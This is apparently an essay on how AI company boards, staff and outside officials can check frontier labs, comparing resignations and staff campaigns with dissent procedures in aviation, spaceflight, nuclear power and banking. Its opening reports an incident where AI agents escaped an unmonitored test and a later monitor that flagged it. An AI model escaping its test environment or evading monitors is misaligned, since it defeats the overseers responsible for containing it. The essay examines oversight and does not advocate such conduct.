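OpenAI's new monitoring system would probably have handled the Hugging Face incident better than any committee. When the company replayed the record of the incident through the system, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so the result does not show how well it would detect a different kind of escape. The result is still good evidence that the company could have prevented the damage by monitoring its tests.

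Directors could have made a difference earlier by asking whether OpenAI should run such tests without monitoring. It is unclear whether the SSC could have insisted on an answer. The 2025 conditions let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. They also let it require "mitigation measures", which would seem to include monitoring every dangerous test. But the only drastic measure the Delaware Department of Justice mentioned is halting a release, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the committee has no power to stop a training run. The attorneys general could settle the point by asking OpenAI to confirm in writing that the committee has this power.

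State officials might also ask a judge to act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models. The state wants a court to order the company to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

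Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its safeguards, thezvi reports. Such an order would bind OpenAI's management regardless of what its directors thought. It would also leave the decision to a judge who knows far less about the models than Kolter or Christiano and probably could not lift the order as quickly as the committee could approve a restart.

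## Resignations and staff campaigns

Engineers who cannot stop a model can still refuse to work on it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and called trying to change it by complaining, arguing or organising "voice".

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about teaching are often the first to move their children elsewhere. Losing a few pupils hardly affects the school, but those parents would have complained the loudest, so the school can keep getting worse with less opposition.

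A threat to resign gives managers a reason to listen, but staff can make it only while they still work there. Hirschman also pointed out that leaving does not protect people from harm that affects everyone. A researcher who expects an AI company to cause a catastrophe will be no safer after resigning, and so has a reason to stay and argue. That reason can become an excuse for staying. Hirschman described officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where colleagues came to treat their objections as a routine part of meetings.

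### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the next year. They cited concerns about governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Amodei later said on a podcast that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", expressing a preference for leaving over trying to change a company from within. OpenAI said it supported the group's new project and expected it to focus more on research than on products.

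OpenAI did not become more cautious in any obvious way after Anthropic's founders left, and it launched ChatGPT two years later. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft that December. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November, so OpenAI might have written one anyway. The departure also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and both companies now cite competition as a reason not to slow down alone.

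The departure also left OpenAI with fewer internal critics. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and nearly all the staff demanded his return, some of the senior people who had doubted OpenAI's leadership the longest had been gone for almost three years. They were not there to argue with their colleagues, though nobody can know whether they would have changed the outcome.

### The Superalignment team

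OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would get in any one year.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but their accounts agree with what Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly about the shortage. OpenAI did not publish the share the team received.

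Leike resigned that month, shortly after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever. Leike said that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across other research groups. It announced the SSC eleven days after Leike gave his reasons. His resignation probably contributed, because the committee dealt with the subject he had complained about. But OpenAI was starting to train its next major model and facing public anger over its exit agreements, so it had other reasons to want a new committee. Leike had asked for computing power, and nothing public suggests that the researchers who continued the team's work received it.

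Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI, and that only about 16 were left by August. He thought they had given up one by one rather than leaving as a group. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October, and that team closed too, according to The Next Web.

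As in Hirschman's example of the school, each departure seems to have made it harder for the remaining staff to influence managers. But the causation could also run the other way. If managers had already stopped listening, researchers left because they had little influence, and their leaving did little to reduce it.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values guided what it did. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he left to write and study poetry. His letter did not identify a decision that Anthropic should reverse, so the company had little to respond to, and no public change followed. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, was more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT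 because it could use what people had confided to the chatbot.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much larger audience. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

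Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was trying its best and that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed Coxon. Their support matters for Hirschman's theory because one person's exit made it easier for others to speak while keeping their jobs.

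Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have started vesting two months later. He kept his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked him about them, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. By mid-November he had pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. At Stanford he also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, and might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research.

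Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR. Rai (2026) writes in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wanted companies to disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check that they meet minimum standards. Benton gave up less of his ability to press for change than most people who resign, because METR's job is to evaluate AI companies.

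David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI releases systems, then finds and fixes problems, and that this guarantees failures that grow as the models improve. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson admitting that his announcement had become "something of a cliché". He was probably right, and a company can expect each new resignation to attract less attention unless the person leaving reveals new facts.

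#### What the resignations changed

Judging by the dates, these resignations did not prompt some of the safety measures taken around the same time. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board the day after Coxon resigned, but the search must have begun earlier, because finding and vetting a director takes more than a day. OpenAI also already had an October deadline to fill the role. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, five days before Robinson's essay.

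The new access for outside evaluators is a better candidate for a change that the resignations caused. Altman promised it in September, and Anthropic gave METR's staff desks in October. Benton had publicly asked for independent checks, and Coxon had made the subject front-page news. But the Hugging Face break-in and the official inquiries that followed had already put OpenAI under pressure. The resignations probably made the companies move faster and promise more than they otherwise would have. Showing that they were decisive would require internal documents or an executive's testimony.

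### Google's staff protests

The best-known campaign by technology staff who stayed in their jobs began at Google in 2018. Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in which they said that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen employees resigned.

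On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Gizmodo reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that the protest contributed to the decision, because Greene herself gave it as a reason. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

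Later protests were less successful. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 of them within days and more the following week, and kept the contract. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Time magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. By that spring, about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to join a union, according to the Financial Times.

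Money explains part of the difference. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although Google hoped it would grow, while Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. Google had also laid off 12,000 people in 2023, so its employees had more reason to fear for their jobs. The sit-ins also disrupted offices, which gave Google grounds for dismissal that signing a letter would not have.

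The promise about weapons lasted less than seven years because the managers who made it could also withdraw it. Staff who win a concession would do better to have it written into something management cannot change alone, such as a condition enforced by an attorney general.

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. He praised the wording, which asks for tools to slow AI development later and so lets people sign without agreeing that it should slow down now. The wording also made the letter easy for the companies to support, because it did not ask them to give anything up. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence that staff could win a concession that cost money.

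### Bengio's argument for leaving

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues roughly as follows:

1. No company or country is ready to build highly capable AI safely, and no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.
2. Chief executives will not slow down enough, because of shareholders, profits and the race they believe they are in.
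3. Governments will not regulate them in time.
4. Safety teams are not slowing the race enough either, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.
5. Organisations outside the race could build safer AI, but they lack time and people.
6. So researchers who put safety first should leave.

The first premise has wide support among the people he was addressing, though many of them would accept a small risk if they thought the alternative was worse. The second is too strong if it means executives never slow down, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It is more convincing if it means they would not wait long while a competitor was ahead. The third is a reasonable forecast given how fast the technology is moving.

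Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A safety team can fail to slow the race enough and still prevent accidents, in which case leaving would make things worse. Bengio's argument depends on the stronger claim that safety work mainly helps companies release models. Whether that is true depends on what a company would do without the work. If OpenAI had too few people to test a model properly, it might delay the release, in which case the departures would have slowed it down, or it might release the model after weaker tests. Bengio's argument is therefore easier to accept for people like Coxon, who trained models, than for people who test them.

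The fifth premise is partly about Bengio's own organisation. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He is recruiting, though he says so openly. New staff would help LawZero but would give it more time only if their departure slowed the companies they left.

Bengio describes his own motivated reasoning, writing that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years so that he could continue with work he loved. Someone who is well paid to stay should be suspicious when the reasons for staying seem persuasive, as Hirschman's officials should have been.

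### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest case for using them. He opposes a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi summarises the argument before attacking it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants an international pause but thinks it will probably not happen. He argues that without one, the outcome will depend on whether the companies that reach the most powerful AI first have people who know how to make it safe, so a campaign that drives such people out of those companies would increase the danger.

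Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25%. He thinks it could fall below 10% without a pause if the most careful companies had a good lead and used it well. If he is right, safety staff who leave give up a chance to prevent much of the danger. Judging by how the companies work now, Zvi doubts they would use a lead that well. He agrees that people should prepare for futures with and without a pause, but he thinks a few more resignations could help in either case because they clearly raise the alarm.

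In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that this plan is functionally the same as an openly aggressive race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly so that others do not get it first. This is a serious problem for the case for staying, because staff at every leading company can believe theirs is the most careful, and they cannot all be right. It is less of a problem for someone who stays to block unsafe releases rather than to help their company win.

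### A team with ten objectors

On a hypothetical team of 100 people, ten would object to an unsafe release. Five of the ten are outspoken and each have an 80% chance of speaking up, while the other five are quiet and each have a 20% chance. If half of the ten then leave, objectors fall from 10% of the team to about 5%.

The table gives the probability that enough people object to stop the release, assuming each person decides independently. In the first case, management stops the release if anyone objects, and in the second, only if four or more people do.

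| Objectors on the team | One objection is enough | Four objections are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| Only the five outspoken ones | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| Only the five quiet ones | 67% | 0.7% |

The bottom row shows the outcome Hirschman feared. If the outspoken half of the objectors leaves and management listens only to groups, the team loses almost all of its ability to stop a release, even though the other half stays.

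A public resignation can repair some of this damage. If it makes the five quiet objectors as outspoken as the people who left, much as Coxon's post seems to have encouraged others at Anthropic, the chance of four objections rises from 0.7% to 74%. If it also turns one of the other ninety people into an outspoken objector, the chance reaches 90%, slightly higher than before anybody left. A quiet departure for a better job has neither effect.

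This assumes that management would halt a release if enough staff objected. If it would release the model regardless, every figure in the table is zero, staying protects nobody, and Bengio is right. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Its executives shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, but according to House Democrats, they dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. Before deciding whether to leave, a researcher could ask what happened to the last three serious objections on their own team.

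Sending written dissents directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would also make the company less vulnerable to departures, because a single objection would be enough to get a hearing from directors.

### Threatening to leave together

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing employees and deterring recruits. Staff can use that fear without resigning by threatening to leave as a group.

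Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that employees organise their threats to leave. Alexander argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best researchers threatened to walk out. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. They could also legally strike over a safety issue unrelated to those conditions, but the law would not protect them from being dismissed for it. Alexander does not mention that the law also excludes supervisors. A research lead who directs other people's work, as senior technical staff often do, might therefore have no protection.

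Alexander also suggests that organised staff at competing companies could make agreements with each other. For example, OpenAI's managers might want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read, and say that Anthropic will do it first if OpenAI's staff refuse. Staff at both companies could remove that excuse by agreeing not to work on such a model. Alexander admits that this agreement might be on the edge of legality and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. He thinks staff should organise soon, because AI could start to replace researchers as early as 2027, and threats to leave have little effect when the company no longer needs the people making them.

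Directors can learn from resignations without waiting for staff to organise. Independent directors could interview every departing member of the safety staff, with no manager present, and ask what they had tried to change and who had refused. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he would presumably have told them about the missing computing power, and they could have asked for the figures that week.

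## How aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and banking handle technical dissent

Directors who rely on exit interviews with researchers learn about a problem only after the person who understood it best has left. Aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and banking have spent decades looking for ways to let technical staff disagree with their managers while still in their jobs. Most of these methods were introduced after disasters in which official inquiries found that someone inside the organisation had seen the danger.

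### Aviation: a safety committee of the board

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and inspect work on its behalf. Boeing employs more than 1,000 of these people, and the system works only if its managers do not interfere with their decisions.

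Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. Bad readings caused the software to force down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

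In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, advised the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that he had written to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December and to the board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash. The official investigations did not trace the crashes to factory errors, so Pierson may have been wrong about the cause, but the board still needed to investigate his concerns.

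#### What the board was told

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their duty of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) sets out what they alleged. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly with financial risk. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required managers to report safety problems to directors. After the first crash, events went as follows:

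- **29 October 2018:** The Lion Air flight crashes.
- **5 November:** Muilenburg writes to the directors about it for the first time.
- **23 November:** The board holds its first call about the crash. Attendance is optional.
- **February 2019:** The directors decide to put off their own investigation until regulators have finished theirs.
- **10 March:** The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashes.
- **April:** The board sets up a temporary committee on aircraft safety.

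David Calhoun, the lead independent director, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash, but the company's records contradicted him. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn took his account as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing, which made it easier to infer bad faith, and she let the claim against them go ahead. She also held that the FAA's certification of the aircraft did not excuse the board from monitoring safety itself. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors could not defend themselves just by showing that their models complied with California's SB 53.

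The shareholders had used their right to inspect Boeing's records to obtain more than 600,000 pages, including directors' emails. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, so shareholders of an AI company incorporated there would probably see much less.

Boeing settled the shareholder suit in November 2021. According to the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado (2021), one of the funds that sued, the directors' insurers were to pay Boeing $237.5 million. The company also had to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* adds that Boeing agreed to amend its bylaws so that one person could not be both chair and chief executive.

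#### The reform and the door plug

Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. In 2021 the company appointed a Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, who reported to the chief engineer. The same year, it moved the employees who act for the FAA away from the managers who design aircraft.

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that workers had opened the panel the previous September to repair rivets. Whoever closed it left out all four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded that the panel was opened, so no inspector checked it after it was closed. The NTSB also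 judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate for the two years before the accident.

The board's safety committee had existed for more than four years by then, but it could hardly have learned of the missing bolts, because there was no record to pass on. If it had asked how often workers removed parts without a record, however, it might have learned that this happened often in Boeing's factories. The NTSB called the failures to document such work "repetitive and systemic" and faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix them.

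A panel of experts appointed under a 2020 law was already examining Boeing when the door plug failed, and it reported the next month after interviewing more than 250 people. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes a gap between what senior managers and other employees said about safety. Staff doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Moving the employees who act for the FAA had made retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also found that Boeing paid plenty of attention to the speaking part of its slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but little or none to seeking and listening.

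The panel also looked at executive pay. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022, so an executive who earned nothing for safety could still have received the rest.

Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) has since announced a 220% rise in yearly reports to the company's confidential channel, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. That is the most likely explanation so soon after a scandal, but the number would also rise if the factories had more problems. A better measure would be the share of serious defects that staff reported before an inspector or a customer found them.

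The FAA's power over production probably did more than the channel, because Boeing could make more money only by satisfying the regulator that its factories were in order. After the door plug failed, the agency limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) reported that the company was moving to 47 a month after a successful FAA review.

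An AI company can easily set up a board safety committee, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have one, but the record-keeping that a committee depends on is harder to copy. Aircraft factories are supposed to document every part that a worker removes, so a missing record is itself a warning sign. AI research has been much less formal. OpenAI's rule that every agentic research job must have an approved safety case is a step toward this kind of record-keeping, since the board's Safety and Security Committee could at least ask how many jobs had run without one.

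### Spaceflight: a separate chain of command for engineers

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They had evidence that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints sealed more slowly in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. On a conference call, NASA managers objected strongly to the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, and did not let the engineers vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died.

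The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the NASA officials who gave final approval did not know the engineers had recommended against launching. The recommendation had only reached managers a level or two below them. Thiokol's witnesses also said that they normally had to show a launch was safe, but on the call the night before, NASA seemed to want proof that it was unsafe. The engineers had too little data to prove that.

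The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before the program ended in 2011 and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

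#### Columbia and the technical authority

NASA created a new safety office after Challenger, but the office did not prevent a similar failure. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but the shuttle's managers did not pursue the requests. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling this decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

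The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's safety staff were not really independent, because they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

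NASA adopted a version of this idea. Each project now has a manager and separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. The manager decides on cost and schedule but cannot waive a technical requirement alone. Anybody on a project can also file a formal dissent, which goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter and the manager write down the facts they agree on and their own positions.
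2. They present the dispute to the next level of management.
3. The managers at that level decide and give the dissenter their decision in writing.
4. The dissenter can appeal, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought more foam might come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Unlike the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch in 1986, they were sure that the person who made the decision had heard their objections.

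The 22 shuttle flights after Columbia all landed safely, but this is weak evidence that the reform reduced the risk. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%.

#### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station for the first time. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. Engineers and managers then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could safely come home in it.

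The Space Review's *We failed them* describes NASA's February 2026 report on Boeing's Starliner flight. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. Staff recalled yelling in meetings and compared arguing against the programme to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had made the same complaint 38 years earlier. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one.

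NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created mistrust, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Michael Roberto, a business professor, had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), he sees many of the same obstacles to dissent in the Columbia and Starliner cases.

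But the sceptics won the most important argument, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts returned months later in a SpaceX craft. During Starliner's descent, another thruster failed, leaving no backup on one axis. The investigators wrote that anyone on board would have died if the remaining thruster on that axis had also failed. The disagreement was unpleasant, but NASA's procedures kept it going long enough to affect the decision.

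#### A technical authority in an AI company

A technical authority needs written requirements to enforce, and AI companies have these in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which then decides. If OpenAI used NASA's system, leadership could still choose the release date but could drop a required safeguard only if the group signed a waiver.

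No leading AI company has publicly given its safety staff this power. Mia Glaese at OpenAI and Jared Kaplan at Anthropic are each responsible for both improving the models and checking them.

Staff shareholdings are another difficulty. NASA's engineers earn government salaries that do not rise when a rocket launches on time. At an AI company, almost everyone who could serve as a technical authority owns shares that might lose value if a model is late. The company could pay the few people in that role entirely in cash, but it might then struggle to recruit them.

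### Nuclear power: outside panels and peer review

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from the reactor and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the pressurised water.

There had been signs of corrosion for years. A photograph from 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits streaming down the reactor lid, and corrosion products kept clogging filters inside the building. FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, had not cleaned the lid fully during earlier shutdowns. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their lids by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector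 general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had played a large part in that decision. Once shut, the plant stayed closed for two years.

People who know about a danger can't always be sorted into whistleblowers and culprits, because an employee can argue for the right thing internally and then sign a false report when he loses. In this case, Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the plant, said FirstEnergy had fired him for pressing it to clean the lid. In 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to mislead the NRC about the lid's condition.

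#### Employee concerns programmes

Most American nuclear plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal management line where staff can report safety problems, anonymously if they wish. Federal law forbids retaliation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a plant for it. NRC inspectors also check whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns.

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is the best example of a regulator forcing a company to address staff concerns. Employees there had complained for years that managers ignored or punished them. In October 1996, with the plant shut, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered its owner to produce a plan for handling staff concerns and to hire an outside organisation to oversee it. Consultants surveyed and interviewed the workforce, and the NRC did not let the first reactor restart until summer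 1998. The owner was losing large sums every month, so it had a strong reason to earn its employees' trust quickly.

Davis-Besse also had a concerns programme, but it did not reveal the corrosion. The people who saw the deposits had apparently got used to them. When the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 2004, it required outsiders to assess the safety culture every year for five years, so that the evidence would not depend on somebody deciding to complain.

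SB 53's anonymous channel does roughly what a concerns programme does, but no official has the power to keep a model switched off until a survey shows that the developer's staff are willing to use the channel.

#### Differing professional opinions

The NRC also has a procedure for disagreement among its own staff. An employee who thinks the agency has made a serious technical mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that had no part in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest one of the panel's members. The panel reports to a senior manager, who has to answer in writing. The employee can appeal that answer to a higher official.

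In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. He did receive a reasoned answer from people who had studied his argument, and outsiders could later read both the argument and the answer.

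An AI company could copy this more easily than anything else in the nuclear industry, because it requires neither a regulator nor a measure of safety. Before OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, they had been arguing that the company should preserve monitorability. A panel of three researchers from outside the project, one of them suggested by Balesni, could have read his proposal and replied within a few weeks. OpenAI could still have rejected it, but the reasons would have been in writing for the SSC to read, and Balesni would have had an approved way to get an expert second opinion.

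#### Peer review by INPO

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks watching people work at a plant, then grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades but shows them to the members' chief executives, who meet every year and know which of them runs the plant with the lowest grade.

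*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the industry's belief that one more serious accident at any plant could ruin every nuclear company. Rees describes the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the NRC shut in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO had warned the plant operator's executives for years without much result. Early in 1988 it took its criticism to the board of directors, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

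INPO's members also have money at stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners help pay for a serious accident at any plant. The maximum is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

In 1980, the typical American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year, and now it usually does so less than once. The improvement is not all due to INPO, because the NRC also became stricter and plants in competitive electricity markets lose money whenever they stop. INPO's reviewers also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, though they had the same chance to find it as the company's own inspectors.

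David Robinson called for similar nuclear discipline when he left OpenAI, but peer review would be awkward for AI companies. Most electric utilities were regional monopolies when INPO began, so an engineer who visited another company's plant could not use what they saw to take its customers. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn information worth billions of dollars. METR is a reasonable substitute, since it does not sell models and now works inside both companies. Competitors can also test each other's public models without much risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's.

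INPO's method includes going to the board when management does not respond. This is the part that would help directors most, and METR has not so far used it. INPO could go to the board at Peach Bottom because it represented the whole industry and the company could not ask it to leave.

### Banking: a risk officer with two bosses

Banks make money by taking risks, so employees who object to those risks are rarely popular. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the large British bank HBOS, said he had warned its board that the bank was growing too fast and selling too aggressively. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated his complaints and found that HBOS had handled them properly. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a government rescue.

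After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve required large American banks to give their chief risk officers more protection. The officer must report directly to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The bank must also design the officer's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view of the risks.

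Reporting to the chief executive keeps the officer involved when the bank makes its plans, and also reporting to the board helps protect the officer from what happened to Moore.

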